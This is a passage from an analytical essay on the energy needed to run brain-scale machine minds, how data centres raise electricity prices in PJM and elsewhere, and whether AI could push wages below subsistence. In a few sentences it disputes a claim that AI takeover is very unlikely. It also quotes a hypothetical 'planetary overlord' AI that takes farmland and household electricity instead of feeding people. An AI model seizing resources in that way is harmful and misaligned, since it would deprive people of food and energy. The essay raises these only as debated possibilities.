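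The data centres of 2026 are a more direct test. By Stiefel and Coggan's figures, matching one human brain takes 324 TW, so a 1 GW site could match about 300,000 neurons, or a third of one percent of a mouse brain. Yet sites of that size and smaller run models that talk with huge numbers of people at once, write working software and solve hard mathematical problems. Whatever these models lack, it is hard to believe they have less than a hundredth of a mouse's intelligence.

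Stiefel and Coggan would reply that none of this shows human-level intelligence, because their paper does not accept success in limited domains, such as writing text or navigating a maze, as proof and also requires agency and adaptability. The reply has some force, since today's models learn poorly from new experience after training. But if only brain-scale computation counts as intelligence, the energy figure follows from the definition. A machine using 1 GW that outdid everyone at science and strategy would then not qualify as a superintelligence, although it would matter just as much. Stiefel and Coggan also use their result to argue that an AI takeover is very unlikely, but a takeover would depend on what a machine can do, however little computation it uses.

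### Reworking the equation

A better input would be the computation needed to do what the brain does, by any method. Carlsmith (2020) tried to estimate this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. He compares the task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to cross the river, but a cleverer design might need fewer.

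Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), sets out his main calculation. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends, so a model can leave out or summarise most of the chemistry.

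Carlsmith checked this range against computer vision. An image-recognition network that classifies ten pictures a second, about as fast as a person, needs around 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling that figure up from the small part of the brain that does similar work to the whole brain gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, though he calls some of the scaling factors "very made-up". He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is an under 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses the 10¹⁵ figure as its benchmark for a human mind.

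An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and draws 700 W. With these numbers, *f* is 700 ÷ 12, or about 58, and the equation becomes

12 W × 58 × 1 × 3 ≈ 2.1 kW

12 W × 58 × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 ≈ 17 TW

A machine with three times the computation of one human brain would use about as much power as an electric kettle. A system with three times the computation of all human brains combined would use 17 TW, which is close to the world's primary energy use of 19 TW and about five times its electricity use. If that electricity came from fuel-burning plants that lose two-thirds of their energy, they would need around 50 TW of fuel.

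The 700 W figure assumes that the chip runs at its full rated speed, which real workloads rarely achieve, and it leaves out cooling. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) allows for such losses and adopts 10¹² FLOP per joule for 2026 hardware, which would raise 700 W to 1 kW. The brain's computing power is a bigger uncertainty. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (Ma and Guo, 2025) estimates it at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, thousands of times Carlsmith's central figure. The table shows how the results change on H100s.

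| Computation that matches one brain | Power for one brain | One brain, margin of three | Eight billion brains, margin of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s (bottom of Carlsmith's range) | 7 W | 21 W | 0.17 TW |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (his central figure) | 700 W | 2.1 kW | 17 TW |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (top of his range) | 70 kW | 210 kW | 1,700 TW |
| 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (Ma and Guo) | 4.4 MW | 13 MW | 100,000 TW |
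| 10²¹ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's unlikely extreme) | 700 MW | 2.1 GW | 17 million TW |

Sandberg warned that assuming a number of operations for the brain and then working out the energy "will give you any answer you want". That is true of the last column, which ranges from three times the power of today's data centres to far more than the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The third column depends much less on the assumptions. Even in the bottom row, one machine needs 2.1 GW, about what the on-site engines at OpenAI's Texas campus can generate. The energy supply therefore limits how many such minds can run at once much more than it limits whether one can exist.

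Sharma calculates that all 20 TW of the world's primary energy, if used only for computing, would support about 2 billion brain-equivalents at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. Carlsmith's lower figure for the brain would allow ten times as many. Sharma estimates that AI computing in 2024 amounted to between 10⁵ and 10⁷ brain-equivalents, and he infers that physical capacity is not what limits machine cognition. His inference holds for the present, when data centres use a fraction of a percent of primary energy, but it would not hold for a population of machine minds as large as humanity. At Sharma's efficiency for today's chips, eight billion of them would need about 8 TW on Carlsmith's figure, more than twice the world's electricity use, and about 80 TW on Sharma's own, four times its primary energy.

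### Comparing brains and chips

The reworked *f* of 58 depends on one measure of efficiency, and other measures favour the chips more. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that brains and language models use to produce a word. People speak about 200 words a minute and their brains use about 20 W, or about 6 joules per word. Twelve language models running on Nvidia's H100 or newer chips used less than that. The comparison favours the machines, because a brain also sees, plans and keeps the body upright while it talks, and because a word from a small language model may be worth less than a word from an expert.

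Olin-Ammentorp also compares single operations. If each signal across a synapse counts as one operation, the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule. The H100, at 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, is 2.5 to 25 times less efficient. Most of the 170 AI chips in his survey fall below the brain's lower figure, but some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed that figure, and he thinks the gap could disappear within a decade.

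Memory is where the brain keeps a large advantage. On a modern chip, a 16-bit calculation takes about 0.15 picojoules, according to Ho and colleagues, while reading one bit from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore costs around 500 times as much as using it. Data centres get round this by batching, which means loading a model's parameters once and using them to answer many requests together. For a batch of *b* requests,

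energy per token ≈ (*m* × *b* + *k*) ÷ *b*

where *k* is the energy for loading the parameters and *m* the energy for processing each request. A model that serves one user at a time pays the whole of *k* for every token. The brain runs efficiently without batching. It has very short wires because it is built in three dimensions, and it mixes analogue with digital signals and tolerates noise, as *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) explains. Digital chips burn energy with every tick of the clock, and they usually multiply numbers even when most of them are zero.

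A lone machine mind could need much more than 700 W because of its memory. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses store 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest AI chip in his survey holds 288 gigabytes. Matching the brain's storage would take roughly 200 to 2,000 such chips, which would draw 0.2 to 2 MW at about a kilowatt each. That is still very little power for one machine, but eight billion distinct minds, each with a memory as large as a person's, would need far more than the present energy supply. Eight billion machines could stay near 700 W each only if they shared their stored knowledge, as copies of one model can.

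The equation also leaves out the energy needed to create the mind. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a human body uses as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a language model with 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Running an H100 for 25 years would take about 150 megawatt-hours, so if machines learned as efficiently as people do, a 1 GW site could supply the computation for one upbringing in nine minutes, or for about 16,000 in 100 days. Machines currently learn much less efficiently, and nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would need. Energy could therefore still delay the first one, even if it took little power to run.

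### Landauer's limit

Chips will not go on getting more efficient forever. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

*k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. A memory cell can hold a 0 or a 1 before erasure, but always holds a 0 afterwards. Erasure therefore reduces two possible states to one, and the disorder lost from the memory has to reappear in the surroundings as heat. At 300 kelvins, about room temperature, the minimum energy to erase one bit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

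At this limit, the energy an H100 spends on one operation could erase about 240 million bits. Carlsmith's figures imply that today's multipliers erase around 700 bits per multiplication, so the H100 uses roughly 350,000 times the theoretical minimum. At that minimum, 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 0.002 watts.

Nobody knows how close the brain comes to the limit, because the number of bits it erases is unknown. Ma and Guo's model puts the brain's efficiency at up to 79% of the theoretical maximum. Sandberg considers a simple model in which a neuron erases one bit each time it fires. In that model, the minimum power for a whole brain is less than a billionth of a watt, so the real brain would use about 11 orders of magnitude more than the minimum.

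Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. A reversible computer, whose every step can run backwards, could in principle use less energy, although Stiefel and Coggan doubt that it could work at useful speeds. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) points out that such a machine can record any amount of information with almost no heat if it has enough blank memory, but someone has to produce that memory. Once the machine reuses its memory, it has to erase what is there, and Landauer's limit applies again.

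Ordinary chips will probably stop improving long before they reach Landauer's limit. Each bit needs 10 to 100 times that limit to survive random thermal noise, and chips also use energy to charge their wires and run control circuits. Ho and colleagues combined plausible ranges for these energy needs. Their median estimate was that efficiency will stop improving at about 200 times the H100's level, give or take a factor of about five. Starting from the H100, hardware would take about 16 years to reach that level at the current improvement rate of 40% a year.

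A brain-equivalent at Carlsmith's central figure would then need about 3.4 W, less than the brain itself uses. Eight billion of them would need about 80 GW with the threefold margin, which is one and a half times the average power draw of all the world's data centres in 2025.

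## Who gets the electricity when data centres and households compete for it?

Chips that efficient are many years away at best, and today's data centres buy electricity from the same grids as homes, shops and factories. Almost nobody decides how to divide that electricity, and each buyer takes what it wants at the going price. When demand outgrows supply, the price rises until some buyers use less. Economists call this crowding-out, meaning that one user's demand reduces what others can obtain or afford.

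When data centres crowd out households by raising electricity prices, a family might turn its heating down after a big bill. More often, it uses about as much electricity as before, because people can't easily do without it, and spends less on other things. The loss would therefore barely show up in electricity consumption figures.

### What a kilowatt-hour is worth

Suppose an Nvidia H100's share of the server, the network and the cooling doubles its power use from 700 W to 1.4 kW, and a cloud company rents the chip out for $2.50 an hour, a plausible price in 2026. Each kilowatt-hour then brings in

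$2.50 ÷ 1.4 kWh ≈ $1.79

The cloud company earns about ten times as much per kilowatt-hour as an American household pays, which is about 18 cents. At a rental price of $1.50 an hour, it would still earn six times as much. In Epoch AI's cost model, a site that costs $8.5 billion and uses about 7.1 TWh a year has to earn $1.20 per kilowatt-hour to break even, which is also several times the household price.

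In Epoch's model, chips and buildings take up about $1.12 of the $1.79 in revenue per kilowatt-hour. A company deciding whether to build can therefore pay up to about 67 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity, which is eight times the price the model assumes. Once the company owns the chips, it gains by running them at any electricity price below $1.79.

A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month pays $162 at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. At $1.79 it would pay $1,611, which few families could afford. But most people would pay far more than $1.79 for the kilowatt-hour that keeps the refrigerator cold or runs a medical device. Willingness to pay depends on money as well as need, so a cloud company may outbid a poor family that needs heat more than the company needs another hour of computing.

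Wholesale prices are usually far too low to make a data centre cut its power use. On the PJM grid, the most expensive month between July 2025 and June 2026 was January, when wholesale power cost an average of 19 cents per kilowatt-hour with all charges included, according to the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent monitor. In a severe shortage, though, the main part of PJM's hourly energy price can reach $3.70 per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that paid that price would do better to switch off an H100 than to run it at a loss. The market could therefore send power to households first for a few hours a year, provided the data centre pays the hourly price.

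### One price for everyone

PJM serves 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. Besides buying electricity by the megawatt-hour, it pays generators to be available at peak demand. Generators receive this capacity price whether or not they run, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers.

PJM sets the price of capacity by auction, as Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. PJM forecasts the highest demand in a future year and adds a reserve, which is 20% in the two latest auctions. Owners of power plants then offer capacity at the lowest price they will accept. PJM counts only the capacity it expects each plant to contribute in the riskiest hours, so 100 MW of eight-hour batteries might count as 70 MW. It accepts the cheapest offers first and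 stops where they meet a demand curve set in advance. Every accepted plant receives the price at that point, including plants that offered to take much less.

On a hypothetical grid, existing customers need 95 units of capacity, and plants offer exactly 95 units at $50 or less. Every unit is priced at $50, so these customers pay $4,750 in total. A data centre then adds 5 units of demand, and the only remaining plants charge $300 a unit, which raises the price of all 100 units to $300. The data centre pays $1,500, while the existing customers' bill rises from $4,750 to $28,500 for the same 95 units.

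Critics object that most of the extra money goes to plants that would have stayed open anyway. In 2025, closing an efficient gas plant in PJM would have saved its owner about $149 per megawatt-day in costs, while the auction price that took effect that June was $270. If PJM instead paid each plant what it asked for, customers might save little, because owners would try to guess the highest price PJM would accept and ask for slightly less.

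The table uses prices and totals from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Each year runs from June to May.

| Year | Price per megawatt-day | Auction total | Monitor's estimate of the part due to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
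| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

These prices do little to discourage data centres. At $325 per megawatt-day, 1 GW of capacity costs $119 million a year, or 1.4% of the $8.5 billion that a 1 GW site costs to own and run.

### How much of the price is due to data centres

The monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates the effect of data centres by comparing each auction's result with what it would have been without their existing and forecast demand. It puts the difference over the last four auctions at $29.4 billion, or 46.2% of the total. The estimates for the two earliest years in the table are calculated from percentages that Lahvis and colleagues report. The four estimates add up to the monitor's $29.4 billion.

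As in the invented grid, a little extra demand raised costs sharply. In PJM's 2026/27 capacity auction, including large new loads raised the total cost by 82.1% but the capacity bought by only 0.7%. PJM had almost no more capacity to buy, so the new demand mostly raised the price it paid for capacity from existing plants.

The monitor's estimate falls from $9.3 billion to $6.3 billion over the four auctions, while the data centre demand in PJM's peak forecast rises from 7.9 GW to 21.5 GW. Price limits probably explain most of this contradiction. Since the 2026/27 auction, PJM has had a price cap of about $325 and a floor of about $175, under an agreement with state governors and the federal regulator. The cap keeps the actual price from rising with demand, and the floor limits how far the price falls when the monitor recalculates it without data centres. Lahvis and colleagues estimate that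 without the cap, large loads would have raised the cost of the 2027/28 auction by 283% and accounted for about three-quarters of the total instead of 40%.

The cap saves customers money for now. When PJM simulated the latest auction without price limits, the total cost rose from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion, and the price was about $555 in most areas and $777 in the Chicago area.

The monitor expects the $29.4 billion to keep growing until PJM changes how it handles large data centres, according to the trade publication Utility Dive (2026). Much of the money is for data centres that have not been built. Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion in the 2027/28 auction was for unbuilt sites that might open in time. PJM's forecasts of such demand have a mixed record. In the summer of 2025, large new loads were 14% above the forecast in the Chicago area and 12% above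 it in Dominion's area, mostly in Virginia, but in three other areas the forecast loads did not appear at all. If a data centre opens late or is cancelled, other customers will have paid more to reserve capacity for it.

These estimates may be too high. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, wants PJM to buy capacity for data centres in a separate auction, and a large estimate helps his case. More importantly, the estimates take data centres out of one auction without accounting for how the rest of the industry would have developed without them. With lower demand, owners might have closed more old plants, which would have made prices higher than the comparison suggests.

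High capacity prices have so far attracted few of the new plants that are supposed to bring the price down eventually. PJM (2026) reports that its latest auction secured 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, and that total capacity fell 6,831 MW short of the reliability requirement. A year earlier, PJM (2025) said that developers had approval for more than 46,000 MW of projects they had not yet built, partly because of permits and supply chains. The cost of new gas plants has also risen, from about $1,100 per kilowatt in a 2022 estimate to as much as $3,000 now. For now, higher prices have moved money from customers to the owners of existing plants without adding much supply.

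### What reaches a household bill

The auction adds less than its $16.4 billion total to customers' bills. Some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts, so the auction price doesn't affect all their costs. Capacity is also only one part of the wholesale cost, and a bill includes local wires, taxes and other charges.

The monitor's figures per megawatt-hour are a better guide. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour. Without the effect of data centres on capacity prices, Monitoring Analytics calculates, it would have cost $103.40. The difference of $11.11 is about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. If utilities passed all of it on equally, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay

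900 × $0.01111 ≈ $10 a month

That is around 6% of a $162 bill. The actual cost per household may be somewhat higher, because capacity charges depend on peak demand and homes use a larger share of their electricity at peak times than data centres do. But a household whose utility has its own plants may pay much less.

The $11.11 covers only capacity. Data centres also raise the price of electricity itself, because PJM has to run more expensive plants to supply them, and they require new transmission lines. Bowring told Utility Dive that customers were paying for both. Households therefore probably pay more than the $10, but the monitor's calculation doesn't show how much more.

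New Jersey is especially exposed to auction prices because its utilities buy electricity through PJM's markets. The capacity price in the state's zones rose from $53 per megawatt-day in 2024/25 to $334 in 2027/28. Higher capacity prices caused part of the roughly 17% to 20% increase in average bills in 2025.

Households can end up paying for data centres in other states, since one auction covers the whole region. In *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, Phillips quotes David Lapp, the state's official advocate for electricity customers: "Hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland." Lapp's office says PJM's rules assign Maryland customers $2 billion of the cost of transmission projects that data centres made necessary, which would add about $1.6 billion to their bills over ten years.

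How much a household pays can depend on which utility serves it. Lapp's office also estimated how much PJM's first plan for a one-off purchase to cover the capacity shortfall would add to monthly bills if residential customers bore the whole cost. The estimate was up to $10.63 for Potomac Edison households and 39 cents for Baltimore Gas and Electric households. PJM has since changed the plan, so neither figure is a forecast of actual bills.

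### Fuel, storms and the design of the auction

Data centres' effect on capacity prices accounts for less than a third of the recent rise in PJM's wholesale costs. The table breaks down the rise using the monitor's figures.

| Cost per megawatt-hour | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity itself | $49.21 | $72.68 | 61% |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | 34% |
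| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | 3% |
| Everything else | $1.73 | $2.32 | 2% |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | 100% |

Even if the full $11.11 had been added to prices within the past year, it would account for only 29% of the $38 increase. The price of electricity itself rose by more than twice that amount.

Much of this came from Winter Storm Fern, which hit PJM in late January 2026. Wholesale power cost $191 per megawatt-hour that month. The average for the other five months was about $96, so January added nearly $19 to the half-year average. PJM relies heavily on gas in cold weather, when homes also need it for heating. According to an August edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), the power plant owners who answered its survey bought 84.8 million MMBtu (a standard unit of heat) of gas for the last eight days of January. That was enough to run roughly 55,000 MW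 of gas plants around the clock for those eight days.

Data centres probably added to the January price spike too. They increase demand during a cold snap, and when supplies are tight a small increase can raise the price for everybody. But total electricity use in PJM was only 2.5% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, so most of the spike surely came from the weather and the gas market.

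PJM's own rules also raised prices. Before the 2025/26 auction, it changed how it credits power plants, which reduced the capacity its plants counted for. The monitor's estimate implies that even without data centres, that auction would have cost about $5.4 billion, more than twice the previous year's $2.2 billion. Part of that increase is due to accounting, because Dominion's large service area joined the auction that year.

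*Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts most of the blame on PJM. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its energy model to clients, so it has a commercial reason to claim its model is better than PJM's.

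Boswall and colleagues and the monitor could both be largely right. If PJM underestimates how much its plants can supply, each new data centre raises the price more than it otherwise would. Either correcting that error or removing the data centres might then lower the price a lot, so adding the $12 billion to the $29.4 billion would count some of the same money twice. It also makes little sense to ask which is the real cause. Customers would benefit from correcting the model even if data centre demand kept growing.

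### When new demand lowers rates

New customers can also make electricity cheaper for everyone. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed: the poles, wires and substations cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. Suppose an invented utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so each kilowatt-hour has to cover 10 cents. A data centre that buys another 2 TWh adds to those costs too:

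with $100 million of new equipment: $1.1 billion ÷ 12 TWh ≈ 9.2 cents

with $300 million of new equipment: $1.3 billion ÷ 12 TWh ≈ 10.8 cents

A new customer generally lowers the average price of electricity if serving it adds less cost per kilowatt-hour than existing customers already pay. This is easiest on a grid with spare capacity. A data centre that shuts down at peak times can also use existing equipment without forcing the utility to build more.

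Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, compared how retail electricity prices changed in different US states between 2019 and 2024. They used a statistical method called regression to estimate the effect of each factor while accounting for the others. Prices tended to rise less, or to fall after adjusting for inflation, in states where electricity use grew faster. Fuel prices, storms, wildfires and spending on ageing local networks pushed prices up.

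This is good evidence that growing demand does not have to raise bills, but weaker evidence about how data centres affect bills now. The period studied ended before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025, and for most of it US grids had more spare capacity than they do today. Companies may also choose states where electricity is already cheap and likely to stay cheap, which would make growth appear to hold prices down more than it does. And because large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than homes, the average price across all customers can fall as data centres arrive even if no household's rate changes.

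Recent figures from PJM are less encouraging. Its total transmission costs rose by 8.3% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while electricity use rose by 2.5%, so transmission became more expensive per megawatt-hour. Replacing old lines may account for some of the cost increase, but the extra demand wasn't enough to offset it.

I expect data centres to keep lowering household bills in some places and raising them in others. In an area with spare power plants and lines, a data centre that pays for its own connection can lower its neighbours' bills. In PJM, where supply falls short of the reliability requirement, new demand is likely to raise bills for several years. State laws and special tariffs for large customers can shift some of the cost back to data centres.

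### Ireland

Data centres use a larger share of the electricity in Ireland than in almost any other country. According to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, their share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023, when urban homes used 18%.

Ireland supplied this electricity to data centres by generating and importing more, not by taking it from homes. Data centres' share of consumption rose from 5% in 2015 to 21% in 2023. If everyone else's use had stayed the same, that rise would have required total consumption to grow by 20%. Total consumption grew by roughly that much, and data centres used most of the increase.

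Data centres in Ireland have put pressure on firm generating capacity and on costs. After warnings in 2021 and 2022 that supplies were running short, Ireland arranged for temporary emergency generators, which electricity customers pay for through network charges. Data centres were only one cause of the shortage, along with breakdowns at older plants and delays to new ones. Irish households also pay some of the highest electricity prices in Europe, but Ireland relies on imported gas and has a scattered population that is expensive to connect, so the high prices alone don't show how much data centres cost households.

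### The 2026 gas shock

The 2026 crisis in the Strait of Hormuz caused a much more severe shortage, which led Bangladesh and Pakistan to cut their electricity use. Tankers carrying liquefied natural gas can divert to a buyer who offers more, so a country that can't afford the new price may lose gas it had expected to receive.

In principle, data centres can contribute to this kind of crowding-out from thousands of kilometres away. At the efficiency the PJM monitor assumes for gas plants, a gas price of $20 per MMBtu adds 16 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour. The owner of an H100 that earns $1.79 per kilowatt-hour can afford that, but a household in Dhaka or Karachi, or a government that subsidises its bills, might not be able to.

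Data centres used too little gas to have caused the shortage, however. Even if gas plants had generated half of the 485 TWh that the world's data centres used in 2025, they would have burned about 46 billion cubic metres of gas at 50% efficiency. The crisis removed more than twice that much, around 100 billion cubic metres, or nearly a fifth of the roughly 550 billion traded as LNG each year. Much of the gas that data centres rely on is also burned in the United States, where terminal capacity limits LNG exports.

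The IEA attributes the power cuts in Bangladesh and Pakistan to the loss of fuel, and does not suggest that either country cut off people's power to keep data centres running. But because most data centres have diesel generators, they may stay on in any rolling blackout while nearby homes lose power, even if nobody decides to put computing first.

A government could also make that choice deliberately. In May 2025, Pakistan announced that it would set aside 2,000 MW for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. The plan was meant to use surplus capacity, since Pakistan had more power plants than its customers could afford to use. But the gas plants in that surplus can't run without gas. If the data centres open and another fuel shortage comes, Pakistan will have to decide whether to keep reserving the 2,000 MW for them.

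## Could people be priced out of energy altogether?

Most families in rich countries could pay a bigger electricity bill by cutting other spending, but not if they lost their wages while energy prices rose. Some economists and AI researchers think advanced AI could cause both, by doing the work people are paid for and using the energy they need. Others think human work will stay valuable however capable AI becomes.

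### Comparative advantage

The economics writer Noah Smith made the best-known case for optimism in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). He accepts that AI may one day do every job better than people, but thinks most people could still have well-paid work because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that each party gains by doing the work for which it gives up the least other output, even if another party is better at everything. For example, an investor who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary because typing would take time away from his deals.

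Smith's main example is a doctor's appointment. A given amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value an hour doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. To complete the example, suppose the same person would produce $20 an hour as an engineer.

| | AI's output | Person's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as doctor, person as engineer | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |
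| AI as engineer, person as doctor | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |

The AI is five times as good a doctor, but seeing the patient would cost $2,000 of engineering. The person therefore gets the job.

This works only while AI is scarce. If someone can supply more computing for $50 an hour, a second AI can see the patient while the first does the engineering. The human doctor, who produces a fifth as much, can then charge at most $10 an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine and still has work if she accepts that wage.

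Smith's argument therefore depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people. He thinks computing power is the most likely one, and cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too. He writes that if more energy were enough to produce more computing power, it could make economic sense to starve people to run more AI. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called plentiful jobs possible, not certain. They depend on limits such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the energy and land that data centres can use.

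For now, computing is scarce enough for Smith's argument to hold. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once. If each agent worked around the clock at the speed of a person, together they would do the work of 145 to 750 million full-time workers, or 4% to 21% of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. But the same memory could run billions of agents on efficient open models, so the scarcity may not last if those models become good enough.

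Smith argues that even enormous amounts of computing won't make AI cheap to use, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more from AI, and AI will therefore always have something more valuable to do than see patients. This is true if the amount of computing is fixed. If companies can keep building more, competition pushes the price towards the cost of building and running one more unit. Tap water is cheap, even though people would pay a great deal for their first glass each day, because utilities can supply more of it at low cost.

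### Work without a living wage

The software entrepreneur Steve Newman replied to Smith within days in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, pointing out that AI may do work more safely as well as faster. If an AI's operation is worth $1,000 more to a patient than a human surgeon's because it is less likely to go wrong, the patient would choose the AI even over a surgeon who worked for free, unless the AI charged at least $1,000. Explaining a task to a person may also take longer than having an AI do it, and jobs may change too quickly for people to retrain.

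In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange that followed, Newman asked why a "planetary overlord" who cared only about output would feed people at all. The overlord could instead cover farmland with solar panels, use the electricity from people's homes for construction, and build more chip factories. Smith answered that this would make sense only if energy could easily be turned into computing, which depends on the technology.

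Smith and Newman ended up largely agreeing that people would be safe if there were a natural limit on making AI, if governments imposed one, or if everyone shared in the wealth. Otherwise, a large part of the population could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. Newman doesn't expect a serious natural limit. If he is right, comparative advantage offers little protection, and people's living standards depend on politics.

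Comparative advantage determines who should do which job, but that job may still pay too little to buy enough food, as Matthew Barnett argues in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025).

Horses are the usual example. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes a farmer with three acres to plough each day. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods (one ton-mile is a ton moved one mile), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing, because it gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor can haul another 10 ton-miles. If hauling earns 20 cents a ton-mile, that adds $2 a day. If the horse costs $3 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

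Demand for horses had survived earlier inventions. Railways destroyed the long-distance coach trade, but goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. But the combustion engine could eventually replace horses in almost every task. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960.

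The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but this did not save farm horses, which also needed a stable, a vet and a good deal of the farmer's time. People might face the same problem if AI made most goods cheaper while land and energy became more expensive.

*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) gives three reasons people may do better than horses did when engines replaced them. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at nearly everything, whereas AI's lead over people varies from task to task, which leaves people more room to specialise. People can also use new technology, whereas horses couldn't drive tractors. And people own the AI, so they can spend the proceeds on things other people make.

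The second reason depends on how quickly tools for people improve compared with machines that need no people. In a simple model posted beneath the horse essay by its author, wages hold steady if the tools improve at least a third as fast as the machines. If full automation improved by 10% a year, the tools would have to improve by about 3.3% a year, and at only 1% to 2%, human labour would eventually become obsolete in the model. Ownership seems a more important difference between people and horses, because horses owned nothing and lived entirely on what their labour was worth to someone else.

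### Competing for a fixed resource

In 1798, Thomas Malthus argued that population grows until a shortage of food stops it. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, apply this idea to machines. They start with an economy in which machines can do any work that people do:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Adding machine labour lowers the wage at first, and owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. This gives the owners a reason to build more capital, and if nothing else is scarce, the wage can then return to where it started.

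A fixed resource, such as land or a limited energy supply, prevents that recovery. Machines and people compete for it, its price rises, real wages fall, and its owners collect the gains.

Barnett's essay uses an equation that shows how far wages could fall. Treating energy as the fixed resource W, it becomes

Y = A × L^*a* × K^*b* × W^*c*

where L is all labour, human and machine, A is the level of technology, and *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of income that go to labour, capital and energy. In a competitive market, an hour of labour earns *a*Y ÷ L and a unit of energy costs *c*Y ÷ W. Dividing the first by the second gives the energy that an hour's wage can buy:

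energy per hour of work = (*a* ÷ *c*) × (W ÷ L)

Technology and capital drop out of this equation because they raise the price of energy as much as they raise wages. Workers can buy more energy per hour of work only if the energy supply grows faster than the total amount of labour.

Suppose labour receives 60% of income and energy 10%. People use roughly 430 EJ of final energy (energy as it reaches users, such as electricity and petrol) a year. If 3.6 billion people each work 2,000 hours a year, that is about 17 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per hour worked. By the equation, the average hourly wage buys six times as much, or about 100 kWh. If machines raised the total amount of labour fiftyfold and the energy supply stayed the same, an hour's work would buy only 2 kWh.

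AI is a long way from pricing people out of energy altogether. Even the high estimate of 750 million worker-equivalents would increase total labour by only about a fifth. The equation fixes energy's share of income at 10%, however scarce energy becomes. If other inputs are poor substitutes for energy, energy owners would take a growing share of income and wages would fall faster. Wages would hold up better if machines can't do everything people do.

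Barnett thinks rapid innovation will probably support wages for many years, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is hard to believe. His personal guess, which doesn't come from the equation, is that wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

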